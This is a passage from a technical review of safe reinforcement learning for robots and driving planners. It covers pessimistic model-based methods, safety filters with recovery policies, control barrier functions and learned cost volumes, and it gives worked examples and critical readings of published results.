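where the average runs over the model's own rollouts. The function u must be at least as large as the model's error in predicting the next state, and β bounds the future cost that such an error could affect. A policy that meets the limit with the charge included therefore also meets it in reality.

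For a small environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the paper gives a u that is large enough with probability 1 − δ:

u = √( |S|/(8n) × ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. For a grid of 64 cells with four actions, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, u is 0.89. If the cost is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, β can be as large as 100, so the penalty is about 88 per step. Four times as much data would only halve it. With penalties this large, there may be no policy that meets the limit, as the paper acknowledges.

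CAP therefore replaces γβ with an adjustable weight κ and updates it after each episode from the real cost J:

κ_new = max(0, κ + α(J − b))

With a learning rate α of 0.01, an episode that exceeds the limit by 10 raises κ by 0.1. Updating κ this way makes the method usable, but the proof no longer applies. κ falls as long as the agent stays below the limit and rises only after an episode has exceeded it.

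In 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward without a single violation during training, while every fixed κ led to violations. The harder tests had less clean results:

- **A running robot with a speed limit.** After 100,000 steps, CAP had a cost of 144 against a limit of 152, and it had exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 episodes. FOCOPS, a model-free algorithm, earned 9% more reward after a million steps, but had exceeded the limit in about 203 episodes and was still slightly above it.
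- **A racing game from images, where any skid counts as a cost.** CAP's final cost was 0.4, just above the limit of zero. It had skidded in 93 of its 200 training episodes, compared with 172 for FOCOPS over the same number of steps.

In the racing game, u was the disagreement between several predictors of the next latent state. For the running robot, u was the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted. This standard deviation estimates noise, which may not shrink with experience, so the good result for the robot is weaker evidence for penalising epistemic uncertainty.

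### Staying safe during training

LAMBDA and CAP both violate their limits while learning. CERL, the agent that As, Krause and Sukhija built, aims to avoid this. It trains an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, evaluates the policy under each, and uses the highest cost. It also replaces the Lagrangian penalty with a logarithmic barrier. In a form to be maximised, the objective is

reward + η ln(b − worst predicted cost).

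The barrier pushes the policy away from the limit with a strength of η divided by the remaining margin, so the push is 0.1η when the predicted cost is 10 below the limit and 10η when it is 0.1 below. A Lagrangian method lets the policy cross the limit and then pulls it back, whereas the barrier goes to minus infinity at the limit. The optimiser also takes smaller steps as the policy approaches the limit.

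This keeps every intermediate policy safe if the first policy is safe, the functions are smooth and the gradient estimates are right on average. These assumptions are hard to check in practice, according to As and colleagues. They tested CERL on three camera tasks with the Point robot, adding obstacles and running each task five times for 5 million steps. CERL stayed within the limit throughout, while LAMBDA and CPO needed about 1.5 million steps to get within it. LAMBDA finished with slightly more reward in the Goal task.

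LAMBDA is also pessimistic, so pessimism alone can't explain the difference. Yarden As and colleagues say the optimiser is crucial, and a later ablation supports this: ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit during training when an augmented Lagrangian replaced the barrier.

#### ActSafe

ActSafe adds deliberate exploration in a first phase, during which the agent ignores the task and picks whichever safe policy leads to the states where its model is most uncertain. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies pass the worst-case test and join the safe set. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward within that set.

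As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes a known cost function, Gaussian noise, at least one initial policy known to be safe, and dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model with a known error bound. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length T. For 1,000-step episodes, T⁶ is 10¹⁸, so the bound is too large to be a useful estimate of when learning will end, although it does show that learning ends.

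The version for camera images departs from the theory by using an ensemble of recurrent state-space models and adding λ times the ensemble disagreement to each predicted cost, instead of searching for the worst model. The designer chooses λ by hand, and one-step disagreement can miss errors that build up over a rollout.

The evidence matches this split between theory and practice:

- With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored two simple balancing tasks without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the average model was unsafe, though it earned more reward.
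- In three Safety Gym tasks with camera images and ten runs each, ActSafe had far lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly less reward. It first had 200,000 steps, 4% of its training, in which violations did not count.
- In another test, the agent trained in one simulator for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the motor and the floor's damping. Without the barrier and pessimism, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced its reward.

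The unpenalised warm-up is a reasonable stand-in for supervised data collection, but it means the image tests don't show safe learning from scratch, which As et al. say would be impractical for a randomly initialised network without other prior knowledge.

### Can a pessimistic agent still explore?

Suppose a robot has a familiar route with a cost of 20 and could try a shortcut. The cost limit is 25, and three models predict costs of 5, 8 and 30 for the shortcut. A pessimistic robot stays on the familiar route and collects no data about the shortcut, so the three predictions stay the same even if the shortcut is safe.

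This happened in CAP's tests, where a fixed κ of 10 kept the agent from learning either task. LAMBDA's optimistic reward estimates don't solve the problem, because the constraint rules out the shortcut however high its estimated reward is. CAP lowers κ while real costs are low, which will eventually let the robot try the shortcut, whether or not it is safe.

ActSafe improves on this by letting the robot drive a little way into the shortcut and turn back, which is safe under all three models and shows which of them is wrong. In Safety Gym tasks modified to give little reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that explored only for reward, and broke the limit only once. However, its separate exploration phase can waste time gathering information the task doesn't require.

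SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, requires a policy to meet the cost limit under every sampled model and sets a minimum for the total uncertainty along the policy's path. If the highest-reward policy already meets that minimum, the minimum has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration stops, because the models' predictions are close enough for all safe policies. On a pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy faster than ActSafe.

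Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that constrained only the average prediction had higher costs. This is a cleaner test of pessimism than LAMBDA's ablation, because only the constraint changed. However, the race car used a neural ensemble, and Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems don't apply to it.

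Two other methods from 2026 apply the same idea to safety filters. Frauenknecht and colleagues built UPSi, which allows an action only if it can find a continuation that stays safe and inside the region where the model's trust score is high. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a filter policy to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. It reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe algorithms on a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walker. In both methods, new data enlarge the trusted region, so the filter becomes less restrictive. UPSi's theory assumes that this region never shrinks, which retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee.

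Gradual expansion still can't reach every safe policy. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right, but any policy in between hits it. An agent that starts with the left-hand route and changes its policy in small, safe steps will never get to the right-hand one, even if that route is much shorter. Vignola and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that compares SBSRL only with policies it can reach from its starting set through an unbroken series of safe ones.

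## Safety filters and recovery policies

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out, without changing the policy that proposed it. The task policy, which may have learned from rewards or by imitation, proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates how dangerous it is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy that has learned only to avoid danger chooses the action instead.

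With a separate safety filter and recovery policy, the designer does not have to train a single policy to balance reward against safety. One filter might also protect many task policies, or even a human operator, without retraining. This depends largely on the recovery policy, which has to work from whatever states the task policy reaches.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues started Recovery RL with data that included deliberate constraint violations. The data need not show the robot completing its task. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper lifts a red block from among others, they added noise to the controls near the blocks so that some toppled. The block dataset had 20,000 steps, 363 of them violations.

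Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the safety critic on the recorded violations to predict the discounted probability of a violation, and train the recovery policy to keep that prediction low.
2. Let the task policy propose an action. If the predicted risk is at most ε, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot takes the recovery policy's action.
3. Update the critic and the recovery policy using the action the robot took. Update the task policy as if the robot had taken the action it proposed.
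4. Repeat from step 2.

The relabelling in step 3 is essential, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs away instead. Relabelling teaches the task policy that its proposal leads to backing away, which earns little reward. Otherwise, the task policy never learns what follows from its proposal and may keep making it. In the block task, the agent rarely succeeded without relabelling.

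The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest predicted risk. The model-based version samples action sequences, rolls them out in a learned dynamics model, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps. For camera images, these rollouts take place in a latent space.

#### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

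Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding 1 to each count. In six simulated tasks with ten runs each, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The ratio is sensitive to small numbers of violations. An agent with 100 successes scores 50.5 with one violation and 20.2 with four.

The comparison is otherwise a good one because most of the competing methods, including SQRL and a Lagrangian method, also used a critic pretrained on the same violations. They used it to shape a single policy, so the advantage probably comes from handing control to a separate policy. In the two block-lifting tasks, only the model-based version had a clear lead, perhaps because planning over several steps compensates for errors in the critic.

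The physical test of Recovery RL used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms and imprecise cable-driven controls. Using small overhead images, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them violations, and the robot used the model-free recovery policy. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method, but the only other methods tested were a Lagrangian agent and an unconstrained one.

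Pretraining mattered much more than later updates to the critic and recovery policy. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

#### How much warning the threshold gives

The designer has to tune both ε and the critic's discount factor, γ, for each task. On the surgical robot, ε was 0.05 and γ was 0.55. A collision certain to happen in n steps then has a value of 0.55ⁿ, which exceeds ε only if n is 5 or less. Even a perfectly accurate critic would therefore trigger the recovery policy no more than five steps before a certain collision. A larger γ gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value spread the predicted risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

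### Planning a way back to familiar states

*LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for a separate recovery policy. Its agent learns which states it has previously reached the goal from and treats them as safe because it can finish the task from there again.

A classifier predicts from the latent state whether the robot is in the safe set. The training target for a state is 1 if it appeared in a successful episode. Otherwise, it is γ times the classifier's output for the next state, so states that lead into the safe set also score high. A cost head predicts the probability of a violation at each step.

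The planner searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The last predicted state must be in the safe set with high probability, and every state along the way must have a low probability of violating a constraint. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again. It need not return to the safe set, but it should always have a plan that would take it there. New successes enlarge the set, which lets the robot explore further.

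Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated camera tasks with ten runs each. In the simplest, a navigation task, it succeeded in 98.8% of training episodes and violated a constraint in 0.5%. The table gives success and then violation rates, in per cent of training episodes, for the other two:

| Task | LS3 | LS3 without the safe set | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching around an obstacle | 87.0 / 10.2 | 73.6 / 24.7 | 47.3 / 14.2 |
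| Pushing three blocks | 64.8 / 10.7 | 36.6 / 12.2 | 46.6 / 5.4 |

LS3 completed the tasks more often, but it was not always safer. Recovery RL had about half as many violations in the pushing task and fewer in the navigation task. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to Recovery RL spending less time near the hazards because it was worse at the tasks. Removing the safe set reduced success and increased violations in all three tasks, so planning a way back seems to help.

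LS3 also controlled a da Vinci robot that had to guide a cable around an obstacle. In three runs, it became more efficient than the demonstrations it started from. The competing agents, including Recovery RL, failed to learn the task and had more constraint violations. However, LS3's safe set is specific to one task. A state from which the robot can finish routing a cable may be a poor place to start another task, so LS3 does not give designers a filter they can put in front of a different policy.

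### Checking a whole chunk of actions

Model-predictive shielding works well with the many recent robot policies that propose a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used it for a robot that pours rice in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The task policy is a diffusion policy, a network that learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into actions. It proposes 16 actions, or about one second of movement, and the world model predicts the result at every second step. If the predicted probability of failure is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes a new chunk. Otherwise, a fixed fallback policy takes over.

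The robot always checks about half a second beyond the actions it commits to. This form of shielding needs no long-run critic, but a chunk of actions can pass the check and still end in a state from which failure is unavoidable, such as one in which blocks are tipping. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) addresses this by keeping only proposed actions that leave a valid backup. *ContactGuard* (2026) runs its check once, right before the robot touches anything. A separate world model predicts the state after contact, and the filter can veto the chunk if failure looks likely.

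### Latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues put the reachability critic at the centre of their filter. They freeze a trained world model and failure classifier, then train the critic and the recovery policy entirely on imagined rollouts. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state ẑ under the proposed action, and the filter applies the rule

carry out the proposed action if V(ẑ) > ε; otherwise use the recovery policy.

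V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. A negative V means that failure is already unavoidable. For example, by the time the critic flagged the tipping blocks at step 14, the arm could no longer save them. The filter has to act while V is still positive, so although ε could be zero in theory, Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in the simulated block task and 0.3 on the real robot.

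#### A car with a known answer

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can steer left, steer right or go straight. It must avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of half a metre. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, which shows whether each state is safe. The world model learned from images and the car's heading, recorded over 2,000 random drives. A critic used for comparison had the car's true position, dynamics and distance from the obstacle.

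The image-based critic had an F1 score of 0.984, and the critic with full information had 0.987. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. The published counts reproduce these scores only if "safe" is the positive class, and most states are safe. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the scores drop to 0.948 and 0.957, which are still close. The image-based critic missed fewer dangerous states (1.4% against 5.0%) but had more false alarms (2.7% against 1.0%).

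Nakamura and colleagues tested the recovery policy separately from 250 starting states where an exact controller can avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy kept the car safe from 240 of them and the policy with full information from 246. A correct safety classification would not have prevented the image-based policy's ten failures, because the recovery policy itself steered the car into an avoidable obstacle.

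Another experiment used a world model trained on drives without any right turns. The resulting critic labelled states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. These false alarms are cautious errors, caused by an escape route missing from the training data. Missing examples of harm would be more dangerous, because the world model could not then predict that harm.

#### Lifting a block

The second test used the simulated arm that has to lift a green block from between two red ones. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one based on SQRL's risk critic, using the same world model and failure classifier for both. SQRL originally had no recovery policy. It redrew actions until one had an acceptable risk, and Srinivasan and colleagues report that this kept falls to 1% while the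 agent learned a two-dimensional navigation task with hazards. In the block test, the SQRL-based filter instead handed control to a policy that minimised the predicted risk.

The table gives the results of 50 rollouts for each method:

| Method | Safe success | Red block fell | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
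| SQRL filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced failures from 18 rollouts to 10 without stopping the robot from finishing its task. This is encouraging, but the difference could be partly luck, and one attempt in five still ended with a fallen block.

The SQRL filter was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold prevented only three more failures and left the robot unable to finish in 70% of rollouts. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found a similar problem in a much simpler simulated system, where SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states only when the threshold was well chosen. Nakamura and colleagues report a single threshold for their own filter in the block test, so the results do not show how sensitive that filter is.

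#### The bag of Skittles

On a real robot arm, the filter had to prevent spills from an open bag of Skittles. It first supervised a human operator. When the operator gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It merely slowed side-to-side movements, and it did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

The researchers then tested the same filter on two diffusion policies. One had learned from careful demonstrations, and the other had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the researchers had sealed the opening. Each policy made 15 attempts with the filter and 15 without, excluding attempts in which it failed to grasp the bag.

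The badly taught policy spilled Skittles in 11 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. Without the filter, many spills emptied most of the bag. The well-taught policy dropped one Skittle in one attempt with the filter and one in one attempt without it, so the filter did not hinder it.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a known unsafe movement with unfamiliar bags. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the usual red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. The filter began to intervene before the Classic M&Ms spilled but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the usual one, while the transition model had not been trained on how they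 move.

### Giving the constraint as an image

A latent safety filter has its constraint built in, so the designer has to train a new critic whenever the constraint changes, for example if the robot may sweep crumbs to the left today but not tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user give the filter an image of the outcome to avoid.

Instead of using a failure classifier, AnySafe measures how similar the current latent state is to that of the user's constraint image. Raw latent states can be similar in ways unrelated to safety, so a small network called a projector learns to map them to a space where similarity reflects the property of interest, such as an object's position. The margin is the negative of this similarity. The critic and recovery policy receive the constraint image's latent state as an extra input, and during training the algorithm draws constraint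 images at random from the world model's data. The user can make the forbidden region larger or smaller by setting the threshold, which is done by labelling pairs of images as similar enough or not.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the simulated car with 50 different constraint images. The table compares AnySafe with a filter for one fixed obstacle. The published precision shows that "safe" is again the positive class, so the reported false positive rate is the rate of missed harms:

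| Filter | Missed harms | False alarms | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed obstacle | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as the fixed filter, although its critic missed twice the share of dangerous states. Without the projector, the critic missed almost half of them.

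AnySafe tested its safety filter on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. With the filter on, the arm replayed 30 recorded movements towards various forbidden regions. The filter kept the objects outside the forbidden distance almost all the time. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse because many of the constraint images showed places between those regions.

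The safety filter by Agrawal and colleagues does not handle every constraint. They assume that the world model has seen the constraint image in training, and the projector needs detailed labels. In both tests those labels described positions, so an image of a broken cup would give the filter the cup's position but not identify the breakage as the problem.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

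The filters above either accept an action or discard it completely. For a robot that is lifting a bag slightly too fast, discarding the lift is excessive. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α [ Q(z, a_rec) − ε ].

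Q(z, a) is the reachability critic's value for taking action a in latent state z, a_rec is the recovery policy's action, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. If the recovery action has a value of 0.85, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.73, which is 0.12 lower. If the recovery action has a value of only 0.15, the filter accepts a drop of at most 0.015. The filter therefore becomes gradually stricter as the robot approaches danger.

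#### Why the original critic is unsuitable

The original failure classifier's output is nearly the same for all safe states, then drops abruptly at the edge of failure. A critic trained on it rates almost every action as equally safe until the last moment, so it offers no guidance on how to correct an action. Using the same yes-or-no labels, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues add a term to the classifier's loss that encourages a steady slope between safe and failed latent states. In a simulated car task, the added term reduced the largest jump in the margin from one step to the next by 86%, with no loss of accuracy.

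They support this change with a theorem. Let L_ℓ be the steepest slope of the margin, L_V the steepest slope of the critic's value, and L_f the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

The paper concludes that a smooth critic requires a smooth margin, but its experiments are better evidence for this than its theorem. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, not necessary. Its condition is also demanding. With the γ of 0.9999 used in the original latent safety filter, nearby states could move apart by no more than about 0.01% per step.

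A critic trained only on the recovery policy's behaviour seldom sees the actions a task policy would propose, even though it has to compare those actions. Half of the new critic's training data therefore comes from a task-oriented policy.

#### Smaller corrections and fewer stalls

At run time, the filter samples actions from the task and recovery policies, scores up to 7,600 of them in about 10 milliseconds, and picks the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. If none is acceptable, it uses the recovery policy.

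In the car task, 41% of drives were safe without a filter, and at least 97% were safe with any of the filters. The average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter that used the same smooth critic, but about 27% smaller (1.1 versus 1.5) than with a switching filter that used the original critic.

The results with the Skittles bag are more impressive. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions, which they had chosen to make the task policy behave unsafely, safely or unpredictably:

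| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Control barrier function, original margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Control barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not raise the success rate. The robot mostly stood still in cases where it would have spilled without the filter. The new filter could guide the policy to a better grasp, which doubled the success rate. Because the starting positions were chosen to be difficult or revealing, the 80% success rate is not an estimate of everyday performance.

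### Does a filter work with any task policy?

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the recovery policy can take the robot from there, without a failure on the way, to a place where it can stay safe forever. A safety filter keeps the robot safe whatever the task policy does, provided that the robot starts in a recoverable state and the filter accepts an action only if it leads to another one. When the filter refuses an action, the recovery policy takes the next step along a path that is already safe, so the robot is again in a recoverable state. The robot therefore never leaves the recoverable set.

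It assumes deterministic dynamics, a filter that identifies recoverable states without error, and a recovery policy that works from all of them. The last assumption is easiest to meet when recovery is simple. Mootz and colleagues tested filters on a ball rolling through a maze, where recovery meant braking. In all 2,500 rollouts they checked, the ball came to rest and made no later contact.

Learned recovery policies are less dependable. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many of Recovery RL's violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control:

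| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the first two tasks, the critic nearly always flagged danger before a violation, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come too late for any policy to help. On the surgical robot, the critic flagged none of the violations in advance. A better recovery policy would therefore help most in the block task, while the surgical robot needs a better critic.

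Thananjeyan and colleagues find the early alarms encouraging because the robot could call a human instead. That would work for slow tasks. But model-based recovery in the block task uses γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, and with these settings an accurate critic gives at most six steps' warning of an inevitable violation, which leaves a person little time to respond.

A new task policy can also make the critic less accurate by proposing actions or reaching states that the critic's training data did not cover. The block-lifting test of the latent safety filter provides little evidence about this, because the world model had learned largely from the same DreamerV3 policy that the filter supervised. The Skittles test is stronger evidence because one filter worked with a human and two separately trained policies, but all three were handling the same kind of bag in the same setting. Mootz and colleagues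 set their filters' thresholds using random actions and leave it to future work to extend the resulting error bound to the actions that a planner proposes.

#### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. In the maze, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching a randomly placed block. A filter that used the planner's own latent state cut wall contacts to 1% and block contacts to 3%, but it stopped the ball so often that the planner reached only 39% of the goals. With a filter that used a separately trained safety encoder, the planner reached 72% of the goals, with contact rates of 6% for walls and 1% for the block.

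*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting both a robot's collision rate and how often it falls back on its safety system. When no acceptable action is left, the paper's system first brakes, then tries to retrace the robot's path to the last state that had an acceptable action, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over.

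A correction can also put a robot trained by imitation in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, and its policy may then fail to continue the task. In Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues' trials with unpredictable grasps, the best filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 60% of attempts for this reason. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the robot on course by braking along the path that the task policy has already planned. In their tests, this improved task success by up to 68% over filters that react by changing the action, such as control barrier functions. Braking cannot help when the planned path is itself the problem, as when a robot has gripped the wrong end of a bag.

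The smoother filter also loses some of the independence from the task policy that made filters attractive. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues needed task-oriented trajectories to train their critic. When they left these out, the filter produced erratic movements and the robot spilled Skittles in 20% of trials. A designer who replaces the task policy with a very different one may therefore also have to retrain the critic.

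## Learned cost volumes in end-to-end driving planners

An end-to-end driving system turns sensor data into a planned path using one trained network or several trained together. In the traditional design, separate teams build the parts that detect vehicles, forecast their motion and plan a path, and each part has its own goal. A detector may score as well for finding a distant parked car as for finding one that is about to cut in, although the second matters far more for planning.

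Many end-to-end planners sample possible paths and compare their predicted costs, much as SafeDreamer does, but they mostly learn these costs from recordings of human drivers, without a reward or cost signal. Some store the costs in a cost volume, a stack of bird's-eye grids with one grid for each future time. Each cell gives the cost of the vehicle being at that place at that time.

### The Neural Motion Planner

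Much of the later work builds on the Neural Motion Planner, or NMP, first presented in 2019 and described by Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. It plans in these steps:

1. Arrange the last ten laser scans and a detailed road map in a bird's-eye grid. The grid covers about 140 by 80 metres, with cells 20 centimetres wide.
2. Run a convolutional network on the grid to extract features.
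3. Pass the features to two output heads. One detects vehicles and forecasts their motion. The other produces the cost volume, with seven grids at half-second intervals from the present to 3 seconds ahead.
4. Sample paths that the car could physically drive from its present speed and steering angle. These combine straight lines, arcs and gradually tightening curves with different rates of acceleration or braking.
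5. For each path, look up the cost of the car's position at each time and add up these costs.
6. Choose the path with the lowest total.

The network runs only once per decision, so checking another path takes seven lookups. But this means the predicted costs cannot depend on the path the car takes. A world model could predict that another driver will make room if the car starts to merge, whereas NMP uses the same cost volume whether or not the car merges.

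#### Three paths past a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped van 30 metres ahead, while another car overtakes on the left. Here are some invented costs:

| Position | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane, 10 m ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Own lane, 20 m ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Own lane, 30 m ahead (van) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Left lane, 20 m ahead | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Left lane, 30 m ahead | 3 | 8 | 1 |

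All three candidate paths are 10 metres ahead in the car's own lane after 1 second. They then differ:

- **Keep going:** 20 metres ahead at 2 seconds, then into the van at 3 seconds. The total is 0 + 2 + 9 = 11.
- **Brake:** 20 metres ahead at 2 seconds, and still there at 3 seconds. The total is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.
- **Change lane:** 20 metres ahead in the left lane at 2 seconds, then 30 metres ahead at 3 seconds. The total is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

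Suppose the planner changes lane. The cell 30 metres ahead on the left has a cost of 8 at 2 seconds, when an overtaking car is there, but only 1 at 3 seconds, when the car has gone. A grid without a time dimension could not represent this change.

### The max-margin loss

Nobody can label the correct cost of every cell. Zeng and colleagues instead train NMP to give the human driver's path a lower cost than randomly sampled alternatives. For each recorded scene, the loss is

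L = maxᵢ Σₜ max(0, ĉₜ − cᵢₜ + dᵢₜ + vᵢₜ).

Here ĉₜ is the cost of the human's position at time t, cᵢₜ is the cost of alternative i's position, and dᵢₜ is the distance between the two positions. The penalty vᵢₜ is a fixed number if the alternative hits a vehicle or breaks a traffic rule at that time, and zero otherwise. The alternative's cost should exceed the human's by the margin dᵢₜ + vᵢₜ. Only the alternative with the largest total shortfall contributes to the loss.

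Suppose the human in the example braked, the lanes are 3.5 metres apart and the penalty is 20. Keeping going matches the human's path until 3 seconds, when it adds 3 − 9 + 10 + 20 = 24 to the loss. Changing lane adds 2 − 3 + 3.5 = 2.5 at 2 seconds and 3 − 1 + 10.6 = 12.6 at 3 seconds, for a total of 15.1. Training therefore reduces the loss from the crash first, by raising the cost of the van's cell and lowering the cost of the human's cell. Once the crash has a high enough cost, training also gives the lane change a higher cost than braking, even though the lane change was safe.

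#### A ranking, not a probability

NMP's costs rank paths but are not collision probabilities. With these numbers, a crash 1 metre from the human's position needs a margin of 21, while a safe position 30 metres away needs one of 30. Training can therefore give the safe position a higher cost than the crash.

The scale also has no fixed zero, because adding 100 to every cell changes neither the loss nor the choice of path. NMP limits costs to between −1,000 and 1,000, partly to prevent this drift. A designer cannot set a cost limit or an alarm threshold on such a scale without further tests. If every sampled path leads to a crash, the planner still returns the one with the lowest cost.

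*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) replaces the margin loss with classification over a fixed set of paths. It turns each path's total cost C into a probability proportional to e⁻ᶜ. The three paths above would then have probabilities of 73% for changing lane, 27% for braking and less than 0.1% for continuing. These are the probabilities that a human would choose each path, not that it would lead to a collision.

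#### Did the learned costs reduce collisions?

Zeng and colleagues tested NMP on 1,000 recorded scenes from several North American cities. In 0.78% of cases, its planned path overlapped another vehicle's recorded position within 3 seconds. The rate was 1.72% for a network that imitated human paths directly, and 2.21% for NMP's path sampler with a hand-designed cost. The hand-designed cost had only three values, for road, detected objects and everything else.

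An ablation gives better evidence of the loss's effect. NMP's collision rate rose to 1.40% without the penalty for collisions and rule violations, and only to 1.42% when the vehicle detection labels were also removed. The penalty therefore helped NMP much more than the detection labels did.

### Computing collision costs from occupancy

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, object that NMP's detections and costs come from separate heads, so its planner may ignore a vehicle that it has correctly detected. Their planner, P3, instead predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each cell at each time, and computes the collision cost from these probabilities. For each type of road user, the cost at one time step is

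w₁ × o + w₂ × o′ × speed.

The value o is the highest occupancy probability of any cell under the car, and o′ is the highest within a safety margin around it. The second term penalizes driving fast near a place that might be occupied. P3 uses a max-margin loss to learn the weights for these terms and for comfort, progress and traffic rules.

Suppose the car covers three cells with occupancy probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, so that o, the highest value, is 0.3. If a single object accounts for all three values, the probability of a collision at that moment could be 0.3. If the cells are independent, it is about 0.38, so o can understate the risk even when every cell's probability is correct. P3 then multiplies the values by weights and adds them up over time, so the final cost is not a probability either. But engineers can check the occupancy predictions by testing whether cells rated 0.3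 are occupied about 30% of the time, which they cannot do with NMP's costs.

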